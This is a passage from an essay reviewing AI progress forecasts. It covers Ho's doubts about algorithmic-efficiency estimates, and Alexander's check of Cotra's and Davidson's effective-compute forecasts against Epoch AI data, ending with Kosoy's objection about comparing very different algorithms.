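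Estimates that compare a few individual models can go badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that trend continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Ho calls such results dubious and relies on the middle of the range, but admits that his best guess might change from day to day.

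He also doubts that these figures mostly measure improvements in algorithms. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is nearly six years older, yet the two designs don't look that different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by stronger models. An early example of learning from a stronger model is DistilBERT, a small model trained with the help of the larger BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

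This matters for Kosoy's question because an older network can also learn from better data. If Ho is right, a 2017 transformer trained on 2026 data would achieve much of the gain that these estimates count as algorithmic progress. Kosoy requires equal training data, which would remove that part of the gain from the comparison.

### How forecasts based on effective compute fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander checks Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions against later data, using John Crox's 2025 comparison. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's figures, it grew 10.7-fold a year, with 3.6-fold growth in physical compute multiplied by a 3.0-fold gain from better algorithms. The forecast for effective compute and the figure for physical compute are both 3.6, either by coincidence or by mistake. If both totals are right,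 effective compute after five years was about 230 times what the forecasts implied.

They came close on spending and on the price of computing. Their main error was to set algorithmic progress at about 1.3-fold a year, when Hernandez and Brown's data alone would have given 1.7. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, its date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander also repeats a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research that the model treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a single number instead of a range, which made its conclusions look too certain.

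Alexander thinks Cotra's source misled her because matching AlexNet was an easy task, and algorithms improve faster on hard ones. The choice of baseline may matter as much. Cotra needed to know how much algorithms would improve on those of 2020, but the threefold yearly figure matches the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which used data going back to 2012, well before the transformer. In Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, the changes after the early transformer add up to a factor of about 10 by 2023, or roughly 1.5 a year from 2017, which is not far from what Cotra assumed. Their accounting leaves out better data and later stages of training, so those would have to supply most of the difference between 1.5 and three.

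Even with the wrong rate, the method did better than its critics expected. Alexander finds that progress since 2020 has come mostly from larger data centres, and that better techniques have had the same effect as multiplying compute. He also finds that the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected had not happened by early 2026. The closest thing to one came in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, but he thinks this changed the trend too little to upset a forecast that spans many orders of magnitude. He still credits Yudkowsky for arguing that a forecast of the 2050s was too late, because either deep learning would succeed sooner or people would find something else.

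On this record, neural networks have not so far hit the steep diminishing returns that Kosoy thought possible, which resolves one of her worries fairly well. Her question about units is also less pressing for the period since 2020, because early and modern transformers have almost the same scaling exponent. The conversion between them is therefore roughly the same at every compute budget.

But her objection concerned conversions between very different algorithms, and a period without a paradigm change can't test those. Cotra made her forecast after the field had adopted deep learning and the transformer, so her starting point already included both. In 2009, a forecaster might well have chosen support vector machines as the unit for image classification. Three years later, that forecaster would have had to estimate how many times more compute support vector machines needed to match AlexNet,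 and with the same training images, probably no amount would have been enough.
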